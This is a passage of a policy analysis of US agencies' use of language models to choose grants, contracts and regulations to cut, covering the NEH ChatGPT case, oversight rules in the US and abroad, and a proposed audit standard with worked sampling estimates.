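On the seven clearer tasks, agreement among the humans was 0.61, and every model except the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the seven harder tasks, agreement among the humans was only 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. By this measure, a good model was about as reliable as another careful reader. This is a serious argument for using models, especially since 165 online workers did worse on some of the same texts.

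The models matched human labels less often on texts that people disagreed about. On the clearer tasks, a model matched a third person's label about 89 per cent of the time when the other two people agreed, and 66 per cent when they did not. People agreed on one of the concepts, "emotive rhetoric", slightly less often than chance would predict. A better model cannot be more accurate on such a task until someone decides what counts as a right answer.

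Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote the rules for one hard task, deciding whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. They clarified the definitions, said what to include and exclude, and explained how to treat mixed cases. Agreement among the humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 or more. Two of the weaker models got worse, apparently because they could not follow the longer instructions. Capable models were therefore useful, but they helped most once people had defined the task clearly.

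The three readers had no training on the tasks, so a practised team would probably agree more often, and no money depended on their labels. Even so, the results fit the NEH case well. Fox and McDonald disagreed under oath about whether a film on the Colfax massacre was DEI. A newer model's label would have matched one of their answers, but no skill at reading could have shown which of them spoke for the government.

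A more capable model might even have flagged more grants, because Fox asked about any connection and such a model finds fainter ones. It would probably not have flagged the whale skeleton grant, but it might have added projects whose link to race or sex was real but not obvious from the description.

Officials could also make good use of the model to draft the definition. It could propose several, show how each would treat fifty sample grants, and point out the hard cases. An official would still have to choose one, check that the statute allowed it, and put it on file. Fox skipped this step and used a one-line prompt, so ChatGPT in effect applied a definition that no official had seen and that may have varied from one grant to the next.

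### What nobody has measured in a real review

None of these experiments involved officials deciding whether to end a programme. No agency is known to have published a rate of false flags based on specialists' reading of the same files, or how many answers changed when it reworded a prompt. VA and HUD have not said how many flags their staff rejected. The Scottish trial came closest, but it only sorted comments by theme.

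No one can therefore say how often ChatGPT was wrong about the humanities grants, or how much better a newer model would do with VA's contracts. An agency could afford to find out. Braun put about 38,000 short questions to GPT-4o for $12.38, so running 1,162 descriptions through five different prompts would cost a few dollars. It would cost more to pay specialists to agree on a definition and read enough of the grants to judge which answers were right.

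## The rules now in force and what they miss

US agencies are supposed to test an AI tool before they use it for important decisions, and to give the people affected a chance to appeal. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set out these duties on 3 April 2025 in a memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). That same day, Fox told McDonald that more than a thousand notices cancelling humanities grants had gone out. The memorandum covers AI that an agency develops, buys or uses, and AI that others use on its behalf, so DOGE's involvement would not put a tool outside the rules.

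An earlier memorandum, M-24-10, was still in force in March 2025, when Fox put his question to ChatGPT. It required agencies to have similar safeguards in place by December 2024, and Fox is not known to have carried out any of them. Whether he had to depends on how much a model must contribute to a decision before the safeguards apply, a question that also arises under M-25-21.

### Which uses count as high-impact

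Most of the duties in M-25-21 apply only to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact only if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on one of six things, including civil liberties, health and safety, and access to education, housing, employment "and other programs". OMB refers to the access of an "individual or entity", so a museum's or university's access can count as well as a person's.

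OMB also lists 15 kinds of AI use that agencies must presume to be high-impact if the AI is a principal basis for the decision. They include deciding whether someone remains eligible for a benefit, screening job applicants and limiting the reach of protected speech. The list does not mention ending grants or contracts, or repealing regulations. Unlisted uses can still be high-impact, but an official who decides that a use is not high-impact has to explain why in writing only if that use is on the list.

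For a high-impact use, the agency must:

- test the tool before deployment, in a way that reflects the results expected in practice;
- write an impact assessment, have someone who did not help develop the tool review it, and have an official sign to accept the risk;
- monitor the tool for errors and harm;
- train the people who use it;
- provide suitable human oversight;
- offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate";
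- let users and the public give feedback, again where appropriate.

An agency that cannot see inside a commercial model must still test it, for example by sending it questions and examining the answers. But OMB sets no minimum accuracy and does not tell agencies to write down the criterion the model should apply. An official could test a question about DEI, find that the answers were consistent, and go ahead without defining DEI.

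Even for a high-impact use, an agency can avoid the safeguards in two ways. It can run a pilot of limited scale and duration if its chief AI officer certifies the pilot. That officer can also waive a safeguard after deciding in writing that it would increase the overall risk or be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and normally publish a summary. The NEH review could hardly have qualified as a limited pilot, since it ended nearly all the agency's open grants from the Biden years.

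### Would the tools in these cases qualify?

Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The defence agencies usually give for these tools, that a person made the decision, is therefore incomplete. However, OMB also accepts that a model can contribute to a decision without being a principal basis for it.

The case for applying the rules is strongest for ChatGPT's use at NEH. For perhaps 700 grants, a sentence from ChatGPT was the only reason recorded in the spreadsheet, and the recipients lost money from a federal programme. The government could reply that ChatGPT's answers rarely changed the outcome. This argument has some merit, but to make it the government would have to concede that the recorded reasons were not the real ones.

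Lavingia's script at Veterans Affairs (VA) is harder to classify, because a company that sells to the government is not obviously seeking "access" to a programme. A better argument for covering the script is that it could affect patients' health and safety, for instance if VA ended the contract for maintaining ceiling lifts. VA would answer that its staff reviewed every contract the script flagged.

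SweetREX could meet OMB's definition, because repealing a housing rule can affect tenants' access to housing and the definition covers more than decisions about named people. However, SweetREX is further removed from a final decision than the other two tools, and much would depend on how often staff at HUD, the housing department, rejected its recommendations.

The memorandum does not cover simple word searches, because OMB's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules people have written. An agency that cancels every grant containing the word "diversity" therefore has fewer duties than one that uses a language model to find the same projects, even if the model makes fewer mistakes.

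Agencies have an incentive to read "principal basis" narrowly. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised that tools that help evaluate job applicants probably do not count as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Yet pre-employment screening is on OMB's list. Both positions can hold if the tool only assists a human evaluator, but a grants office could say the same about almost any model that produces a spreadsheet for someone to approve.

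### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the safeguards for their high-impact tools or stop using them. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs had completed the required information for 90 tools in use, such as software that helps doctors review colonoscopies, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short.

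Other agencies had not finished applying the safeguards or had reclassified their tools. NASA's only high-impact tool still lacked an independent review. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system as not high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same for two tools, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant. That may have been correct for Copilot, since staff can use a general office assistant for trivial tasks, but reclassifying a tool also removes the duty to apply the safeguards.

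Part of the Department of Health and Human Services screens grants with AI. The department did not respond to FedScoop or post an updated inventory. The National Science Foundation had reported no high-impact uses.

Agencies had barely used waivers. The one FedScoop describes, at an Energy Department laboratory, was for a tool the department had already classed as not high-impact. An agency has little reason to seek a waiver, which it must renew every year and report to OMB, if it can simply decide that the tool is not high-impact.

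FedScoop reported no case in which OMB had made an agency stop using a tool. Grant recipients cannot easily enforce the memorandum themselves, because it "does not create rights or obligations for the public". If a researcher lost a grant after an untested model flagged it, they would have to rely on the Administrative Procedure Act or the Constitution.

Agencies also need staff to carry out this oversight. In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a person involved in AI decisions "untenable" because of cuts (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The official was discussing AI in general, but an agency that uses a model to choose cuts may well be losing the people who could check the model's answers.

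### Tools missing from the inventory

Congress requires agencies to keep an inventory of how they use AI. Under M-25-21, most must update it at least once a year and publish a version. The combined inventory for 2025 had about 3,600 entries, nearly 70 per cent more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Some of that growth came from fuller reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which it said was mainly because it had begun to include research uses it had previously left out.

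FedScoop found that SweetREX is not in HUD's inventory. HUD may have regarded it as DOGE's tool or tried it only briefly. Neither reason would clearly justify the omission, because M-25-21 applies to AI that others use on an agency's behalf, and the inventories include pilots and retired tools.

Leaving a tool out of the inventory does not exempt it from testing or any other safeguard. But the memorandum sets no penalty for an omission, and members of the public who rely on the inventory will not know to ask about the missing tool. Even a listed tool may be hard to understand, because its entry can describe a grant-screening process in a sentence or two without including the prompt or the number of flags that staff rejected.

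### Are prompts government records?

The Federal Records Act requires agencies to keep adequate documentation of their decisions. In August 2026, the National Archives published its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under this guidance, using a model does not by itself create a federal record. A prompt or answer is more likely to be a record if officials relied on it for a decision, shared it with colleagues or saved it in an agency system.

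By this test the spreadsheet that Fox sent McDonald was plainly a record, including the sentences he had copied from ChatGPT. The prompt should be one too, because officials used the answers to choose which grants to end. The National Archives says that if staff use AI to search for documents a member of the public has requested, the agency may decide to keep the prompts in the case file because it might later have to describe the search in court. An agency that ends grants is at least as likely to have to explain its decisions in court.

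But the records rules have two gaps. Text that stays on a service such as ChatGPT or Claude is "not necessarily" received by the agency unless someone saves it in an agency system and uses it for official purposes. An agency may also destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. An official could therefore copy each "Yes" and its rationale into a spreadsheet, treat the chat as intermediary and delete it, leaving a court unable to see what question the model was asked.

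That would be a poor reading of the guidance as a whole. Agencies' records policies must allow Congress to scrutinise their work and must protect the rights of people affected by it, and an agency facing a lawsuit must keep relevant evidence. But each agency has the main responsibility for deciding what counts as a record. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) quotes an official's figure of more than 3.4 million users of AI across government in May, so in practice many of these decisions will fall to the person who typed the prompt.

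Keeping the prompt may not be enough to repeat the test. Lavingia's script is a record because someone wrote it for an agency, but an unmodified commercial product such as ChatGPT is not. If the supplier has withdrawn the version an official used, an auditor can read the prompt but can't run it on that model again.

An agency can also keep a record and refuse to release it, as HUD did with the SweetREX prompt. The public learned of the NEH prompt because the court ordered the government to hand over evidence.

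### A British minister's ChatGPT history

Britain has gone further towards treating prompts as public information. On 14 January 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology received a request for the full ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, its minister. The department refused four weeks later (*FOI2025-00038*, 2025). *New Scientist* magazine then obtained some of the history by asking only for prompts that Kyle had written in his official role. The department had objected that the account mixed personal and official use, according to *You can FOI (Freedom of Information) ChatGPT now* (Shaw, 2025).

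Kyle had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant. The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice* also reports the government's response that ChatGPT did not replace the comprehensive advice he received from officials. None of the prompts it describes was about cutting a programme, but readers could see what Kyle had asked and judge how far he had relied on the answers.

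Shaw thought the government might have done better to argue that prompts fell outside the law. Officials' emails and WhatsApp messages had previously been open to requests but their search-engine queries had not, and prompts resemble both in some ways. One department's decision to release records does not bind other departments.

In May 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees freedom of information law in most of the UK, said in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that material staff generate with AI for work is open to requests "along with the prompts used". If the AI service keeps past conversations, the public body must search them, and it should move official material into its own records system. The body cannot withhold a model's answer merely because the answer contains errors. By contrast, the US National Archives accepts that a conversation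 left on the supplier's service may not be a federal record.

The British right still covers only information that a public body holds, so it does not help if nobody kept the text, and exemptions may also apply. Scotland has its own law, and a search under it can be narrow. In reply to a request, the Scottish Government's *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT* reported that ministers had made no logged visits to ChatGPT from government-managed devices. It noted that the government keeps the access logs for six months, and it did not cover personal phones.

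### Canada, Britain and the European Union

Other governments have rules specifically for AI in public decisions, but most were designed for cases such as a benefit claim or a visa application.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since 2019, applies when a federal department uses an automated system to make an administrative decision about a client, or an assessment that feeds into one. An administrative decision is one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, and clients can be individuals or businesses. The department must publish an impact assessment that rates the system from Level I to Level IV. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. The department must also explain the decision to the client and describe any way to challenge it.

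A Canadian department that used a model to choose which grants to end would probably have to follow the directive, since each termination affects a particular recipient. If ministers used the same model to decide which programmes to close or which regulations to repeal, they would not be deciding an individual client's case.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is broader in this respect. Central government departments must publish a description of any tool that significantly influences a decision with public effect, or that deals directly with the public. The effect can be on organisations or groups, so a tool for choosing grants should be covered, and one for choosing regulations might be. But the standard mainly requires disclosure. It gives recipients no right of appeal, and it is government policy rather than an act of Parliament.

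The European Union's AI Act has the most legal force of these rules but the narrowest reach. The systems it lists as high-risk include those that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to reduce or revoke them. The rule covers only "natural persons", meaning human beings, so it excludes a museum's grant, and an academic fellowship is unlikely to count as an essential benefit. A tool that recommended abolishing a whole benefit would not be judging anyone's eligibility. For high-risk systems, the Act requires human oversight that takes account of automation bias, but the EU has postponed the high-risk duties, so they do not yet apply.

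| Rule | Ending one recipient's grant | Closing a programme or repealing a regulation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 (US) | Covered if AI is a principal basis | Arguable | In force, but agencies classify their own tools |
| Canada's directive | Probably covered | Probably not covered | In force |
| UK transparency standard | Probably covered | Possibly covered | Government policy, not statute |
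| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Covered only for people's essential benefits | Not covered | Postponed |

The rules concentrate on individuals because someone who loses a benefit may have little political influence, while a government that closes a whole programme has to answer to a legislature and the voters. The US and many other countries also have a public procedure before regulations are repealed. These checks work less well when officials end hundreds of grants in three days, because the cuts affect an entire programme but each recipient gets only a form letter.

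### What auditors and lawmakers have examined

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has looked more closely at DOGE's claimed savings than at its tools. In August 2026 it reported that the estimates behind $110 billion of those savings were incorrect or lacked evidence, according to CBS News' *DOGE's "wall of receipts" riddled with inaccuracies and unsubstantiated claims*. GAO could not verify the method behind 96 per cent of the grant savings, and DOGE did not respond to its questions.

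A month later, GAO's *DHS Contracts* (2026) examined cuts at the Department of Homeland Security. The department had cancelled all or part of nearly 440 contracts and claimed this avoided $10.5 billion in costs, but spent $1.7 billion through other contracts in 2025 to meet the same needs, according to FedScoop's *DOGE, DHS axed IT contracts to save money* (2026).

Auditors have struggled to get information from agencies. GAO spent 18 months examining DOGE's data practices at six agencies. Four gave incomplete answers, and VA and the Small Business Administration did not engage, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026). GAO also did not receive all the data it requested from the Environmental Protection Agency for a separate study of how agencies had reviewed infrastructure and climate funding. If auditors cannot get ordinary records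 from an agency, they are unlikely to get the prompts it gave a language model.

GAO has also reviewed OMB's AI guidance, though only on privacy. *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) reports that the guidance fully addressed two of the ten privacy challenges that an expert panel identified and partly addressed the rest. One gap was how agencies should evaluate and audit systems that process sensitive information. Collins also describes a newer OMB memorandum under which agencies collect documents from suppliers to check that language models are "unbiased". Those documents could help an agency choose a model, but they would not show that an official had asked it a loaded or undefined question.

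Neither GAO nor any inspector general, including the one who reviewed VA's contract cuts, is known to have tested whether a model flagged the right grants, contracts or regulations.

Congress does not appear to have passed a law on using AI to end programmes, although the House bill of January 2026 would have OMB use AI to look for outdated rules. GAO's next report on Homeland Security will cover some of the department's 2025 grant decisions.

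## What an audit standard would have to require

No US rule in force requires officials to write down the criterion a model will apply, or sets a limit on its mistakes. Lawyers, scholars and public bodies have proposed stricter standards, mostly for rulemaking, policing or company compliance. An agency would have to adapt these standards before using them to decide which grants, contracts and regulations to end.

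### Who has proposed what

*Adoption of Recommendations* (2023) advised agencies on using software to review their existing rules. It came from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies make decisions. It said that staff should be trained in such tools, that officials should "carefully assess the output before relying on it", and that agencies should explain how any tool influenced a new rulemaking. But the advice covered only simpler jobs, such as finding outdated or overlapping rules and broken cross-references. The Conference expressly excluded searching for rules to eliminate in order to reduce burdens, because the risks and benefits were "still unclear". Two years later, HUD staff were using SweetREX for that kind of search.

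Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at Governing for Impact, argues in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) that an agency should not use a model's output if checking it would take about as much effort as doing the analysis from scratch. For instance, a lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule fits one court decision, but would struggle to check that it fits every relevant precedent. Ascher also thinks an agency should limit its use of these models to what its staff have the capacity to check. He does not claim that courts could enforce these principles.

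The lawyers Ascher and Lewis argue in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that courts may already require something similar, though they call their analysis provisional. Agencies that rely on mathematical models have long had to explain their assumptions and defend their methods. By the same reasoning, an agency would have to explain how it chose and prompted a language model, how it validated the answers, and why it considers them reliable.

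In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes adding a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system to the administrative record. The dossier would cover the system's purpose, test results, known failures and changes, and name the officials responsible for it. People affected by a decision could challenge gaps in the dossier. In return, judges would give weight to an agency's audit of its tools if the audit met set standards.

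In *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense*, the law firm Sidley uses the ruling on the humanities grants to advise companies to control who writes prompts, decide what the people relying on the answers need to know, and expect prompts to become evidence in court.

Other scholars doubt that human review provides much protection. Green (2021) argues that policies requiring it let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for harm. He proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed human checks work. The public would then review this justification, and the agency would need democratic approval before adopting the algorithm.

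Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, that a reviewer can find the errors in a model's analysis only by already knowing the right analysis or working it out, which is the labour the model was supposed to save. They want police forces to stop using general-purpose models in operations until there is enough evidence about how the models behave in particular police tasks.

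Relins and Birks's argument is strongest for long documents, such as Deloitte's report or the legal drafts that SweetREX was meant to write. It is weaker for a yes-or-no flag, because specialists can agree on the right answers for a sample of files and count the model's mistakes. Relins and Birks would still distrust the tool because its underlying model is general-purpose, but an agency's count of mistakes on its own files is useful evidence about the tool regardless.

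### Before the model runs

An auditor would first ask who has the power to end the programme, and on what ground. In the NEH case, the court found that DOGE had no statutory authority to terminate the grants, according to the law firm Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026). Michael McDonald led the agency, but he told Justin Fox "it's your decision". If McDonald had been required to sign a statement of the legal ground before the review began, he would have had to make the decision himself or refuse to.

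This step might have stopped the review at the science agencies, because they had no breach of terms to cite and a judge later ruled out changed priorities as a ground.

The same official should explain why the job needs a language model. Relins and Birks say agencies should prefer a purpose-built tool where one is available, and otherwise record why they are using a language model. If Veterans Affairs (VA) had required this explanation, Sahil Lavingia might have taken contract values from the public database that already listed them instead of using a model to extract them.

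Officials should then write down the criterion and date it before they see any results. It should define what counts, what does not and how to treat mixed cases, and include an option for files that contain too little information. People who know the programme need to help write it. An article in Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, describes an experiment in which computer scientists built tools to advise people on whether they qualified for bankruptcy relief. The researchers found errors and legal misconceptions throughout the tools, although one of the computer scientists had remarked that "this seems very simple".

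If Fox and McDonald had written a definition of DEI together, they would probably have discovered their disagreement about the Colfax film before the grant ended, rather than under oath in a lawsuit. The date on the criterion would also show whether someone changed it after seeing results, as Lavingia did with his prompt. An official may have good reason to change it, but should record the reason and repeat the tests.

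### Testing the flags on a sample

To measure false flags, the agency could draw 300 flagged files at random and mix them with 100 unflagged ones. It would remove the model's answers and rationales, then ask two specialists to apply the written criterion to every file without consulting each other. If the specialists often disagree, the criterion is probably unclear and needs rewriting. If they mostly agree, the agency can compare their answers with the model's. The unflagged files keep the specialists from assuming that the model flagged every file, and give a rough idea of what it missed.

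Such a test would very likely have exposed the faulty rationales for labelling a whale skeleton and old concert tapes as DEI. At the VA, it could have shown that the model was marking safety equipment for cancellation after extracting nothing useful from the contract.

Suppose the specialists find no false flags among the 300. If the true share of false flags is p, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row is:

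(1 − p)^300

When p is 1 per cent, this comes to about 0.05, or one chance in twenty. A higher error rate would make a clean sample even less likely, so the agency can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of clean files gives approximately the same limit. With 30 clean files, the agency could rule out only error rates above about 10 per cent.

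If the specialists find 30 false flags, the best estimate is 10 per cent, and a standard formula called the Wilson interval gives a range of roughly 7 to 14 per cent. The table applies the same method to other results. The final column shows how many wrongful cuts would result if officials acted on 1,000 flags without further checks.

| False flags among 300 | Likely share of all flags | Wrongful cuts per 1,000 |
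|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1% | fewer than 10 |
| 3 | 0.3% to 3% | 3 to 30 |
| 15 | 3% to 8% | 30 to 80 |
| 30 | 7% to 14% | 70 to 140 |

The agency should decide in advance what audit result would make it stop using the model. A 10 per cent error rate may be acceptable if an officer will read every flagged file, but even 1 per cent is high if the flags go straight into a list of terminations.

An error rate also does not measure how serious the mistakes are. A random sample of 300 from VA's roughly 2,000 flagged contracts would have had only a 15 per cent chance of including the one for ceiling lifts. An agency could pass the test with one wrongly flagged contract still on the list, and cancelling that contract could lead to a patient being injured.

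The agency can use the same 400 files to test how stable the answers are. Ascher recommends asking a model the same question more than once, or with slightly different instructions. For the NEH grants, Fox could have replaced "relate at all to DEI" with a question about whether promoting DEI was the project's main purpose, and counted how many answers changed. The agency should also try other models, and at least one prompt worded to favour keeping an item. Someone should read any file whose answer changes. Stable answers can still be wrong, because different models share some mistakes.

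These results apply only to the model the agency tested. Caputo would require a new procedure when an update materially changes a system's results, for example by moving the share of approvals past a threshold set beforehand. In a grant review, the agency could rerun the model on the sample after each update and repeat the labelling if many answers changed.

### From a flag to a decision

Before an official ends anything, someone who knows the field should read the source document. For a grant, this is the application; for a contract, the section describing the work; and for a regulation, the rule, its statute and the agency's original explanation. Anyone who opened the VA's contracts would have seen that many supposedly worth $34 million each were worth far less. For a consultant's report, the reader should also look up the works it cites, which would have exposed the invented books Deloitte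 cited.

Reviewers can still come to treat reading as a formality. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that the mere presence of overseers may create "an illusion of control", and that an organisation may scapegoat the individual reviewer when something goes wrong. It calls for ways to evaluate whether oversight works. An agency could do this by taking files that specialists have already cleared, presenting them to reviewers as if the model had flagged them, and counting how many the reviewers reject.

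Another check is to compare the number of flags reviewers have rejected with the number of false flags estimated from the sample. If the sample suggests that 100 of 1,000 flags are false and reviewers have rejected only ten, about 90 false flags are probably still on the list. This check requires the agency to record every rejection. Sidley notes that the NEH court treated the lack of any recorded disagreement as a warning sign.

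The agency should also save the full prompt, the text it supplied, the model's name and version, each answer and the date. Reviewers should see the prompt as well as the answer, as Ascher recommends, so they can notice a leading question. McDonald did not even know that Fox had used ChatGPT. If NSF had recorded which search term matched each grant, an official could have found the study of leaf diversity without a lawsuit.

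The official then writes a reason for the cut and sends it to the recipient before the money stops, along with the criterion, the relevant passage from the file and a deadline for replying. The official should not copy the model's rationale, because there is "no guarantee" that it is the reason the model used, according to The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026). A different official should decide any appeal.

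The form letters in the NEH and science cases did not allow such an exchange. The agency should not measure its mistakes by the number of appeals, since a small museum may lack the staff or money to object.

### An auditor from outside

The people who ran a review have an interest in its results, so an outside auditor should repeat part of the work. The auditor would need the prompts, the source files and all the model's answers, including those for items it did not flag, as well as permission to rerun the tool. When a supplier owns the system, the agency has to secure these rights in the contract. If trade secrecy prevents disclosure, Caputo recommends that the agency tell the court what is missing and why.

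No outsider is known to have tested the flags from VA's script or repeated Deloitte's code analysis in Australia. An auditor with access could have drawn a fresh sample in either case.

Relins and Birks want an audit body that can forbid a use, suspend permission later and require new tests when a model changes. If no one has the authority to refuse a use, they expect audits to become a cover for decisions made on other grounds. They would also require the body to publish its methods and findings, since it might otherwise be the only organisation able to judge its own work.

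Such a body would be hard to protect inside the US executive branch. The administration fired inspectors general in 2025, according to another article in Tech Policy Press. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ended the long-standing rule that let Congress shield the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president, Caputo reports. The Government Accountability Office, which reports to Congress, is probably better placed to do these audits, but several agencies gave it incomplete answers or none during its work on DOGE. Congress would have to give it a clear right to see prompts and model outputs. There is some precedent, since a 2022 act of Congress created the duty to publish an inventory of AI uses, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen.

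### Is there time to read everything?

A small team could have read the full applications for the humanities grants, despite the usual objection that there are too many documents to read. Fox ran 1,162 grant descriptions through ChatGPT. Reading the full applications would have taken about 580 hours, assuming half an hour each. Six people could have finished in the 14 working days between Fox's first meeting at NEH and the first termination letters. Even at an hour each, a dozen people would have been enough.

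NEH had so few grants that a properly audited model would have saved it no time. Two specialists reading 400 sampled files would need 400 hours. If ChatGPT flagged about 700 grants, reading the 400 flagged files outside the sample would take another 200. The total of 600 hours is slightly more than it would take to read every application without a model, so by Ascher's test NEH should not have used one.

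For larger reviews, the table assumes that specialists test a sample of 400 and that someone then reads all the remaining flagged items, again at half an hour each. The VA row also assumes that Lavingia's script covered all the department's contracts, though it may not have. For regulations, the table uses DOGE's forecast that half would be eliminated.

| Review | Items | Items flagged | Hours to read everything | Hours to test a sample and read every flag |
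|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEH grants | 1,162 | about 700 | about 580 | about 600 |
| VA contracts | 76,000 | about 2,000 | 38,000 | about 1,250 |
| Federal regulations | 200,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | about 50,000 |

At VA, a model could have reduced the reading by about 97 per cent, and 32 people could have read the rest in a week. This is a reason to use one, provided the sample shows that it misses few of the contracts VA wants to find.

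At half an hour each, reading all 200,000 regulations would take about 56 people a year, working 1,800 hours each. That is a large project, but its cost would be small compared with the $1.5 trillion a year that DOGE hoped to save. DOGE had also allowed 240,000 hours of lawyers' time for 100,000 deletions, or 2.4 hours per section. Even if that didn't include reading the section, another half hour would add only about a fifth.

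Half an hour is probably more than enough for a two-line definition and far too short for a rule on aircraft safety. A lawyer can read a regulation quickly and still need days to find out who depends on it. So 100,000 hours is the time needed to read the rules, and deciding whether to repeal them would take much longer.

Public comments are harder to fit into this scheme, because reading 100,000 of them at a minute each would take nearly 1,700 hours. Ascher is unsure whether sorting comments passes his test. He suggests trying a model on past rulemakings, where the agency's analysis is available for comparison, and checking its summaries of new comments against some comments that staff have independently judged important.

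A shortage of specialists may be a more serious obstacle than the number of hours required. The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation* warns that agencies that have lost many staff will find it even harder to oversee AI. Such an agency would have to hire outside reviewers or cut programmes more slowly.

### Audits and elected governments

Supporters of rapid deregulation see career staff as one of the obstacles to it. An essay in Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, argues that "artificial intelligence tuned to deregulation, not legions of self-preserving bureaucrats" should refine the federal rule book. Killmeyer's *Operation Brushfire*, a brief for DOGE that proposed using a language model for regulatory reform, describes the bureaucracy as an unelected fourth branch of government. On this view, an audit standard gives the people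 who run a programme a way to obstruct an elected government.

This worry has some basis, since specialists whose own programmes are under review could call every flag false, and an agency head could delay indefinitely by waiting for one more test. A standard can limit both problems. Political appointees would choose the criterion, subject to the law, and the specialists would only apply it. The government could appoint one of the two specialists who label each file, and an outside person could settle their disagreements. Each stage would have a deadline. For the NEH grants, the whole process might have taken a month or two of a four-year term.

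The veto that Relins and Birks propose is harder to defend for decisions about which programmes to fund. They had police work in mind, where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty. For funding decisions, it might be better to let a minister or agency head proceed despite a bad audit, but only after publishing the result and their reasons. Voters and judges could then assess the decision. Recipients would still have a right to a reason specific to their case and to an appeal.

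A government that wants its cuts to last could also benefit from an audit. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which supports deregulation, expected swift legal challenges to repeals made with DOGE's tool, and noted that courts often examine whether deregulation reflects reasoned decision-making. Feldesman reports that in the NEH case, the court ordered the agency to reinstate the grants and barred it from moving the money elsewhere. The government may win its appeal, but its quick review has so far led to a year of litigation.

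### A sound process with an unlawful aim

In the NEH case, the court found that officials had discriminated against grants for their viewpoint, in breach of the First Amendment. If Fox had defined DEI as support for a particular set of political views, and specialists had found no mistakes in 300 flagged grants, that finding would still apply, perhaps more strongly.

An accuracy test cannot detect an unlawful criterion, so a lawyer with the power to stop the review has to examine the criterion before anyone applies it. The agency should also publish the criterion early enough for others to challenge it. Caputo's proposal that judges give weight to audits needs a limit too. A judge could accept an audit as evidence that a tool applied the criterion correctly, while deciding independently whether the criterion was lawful.

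Saved prompts can help to prove an unlawful aim. Ascher calls the exchange with ChatGPT a kind of "smoking gun" that is extremely rare in constitutional cases. According to Sidley, the government at first failed to give the recipients some of the records showing the use of ChatGPT. Sidley says these records, once produced, confirmed that the court had received "misrepresentations" and that the government had not searched for evidence in good faith.

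Officials who follow the case may learn to write blander prompts. A saved prompt shows what someone asked the model but not why, and a neutral phrase such as "low public value" could conceal the same aim. An auditor with the full list of answers could still look for that aim by comparing similar projects that differ mainly in the people they concern. ChatGPT gave opposite answers for the two NEH projects for veterans, which would have been an obvious pair to start with.
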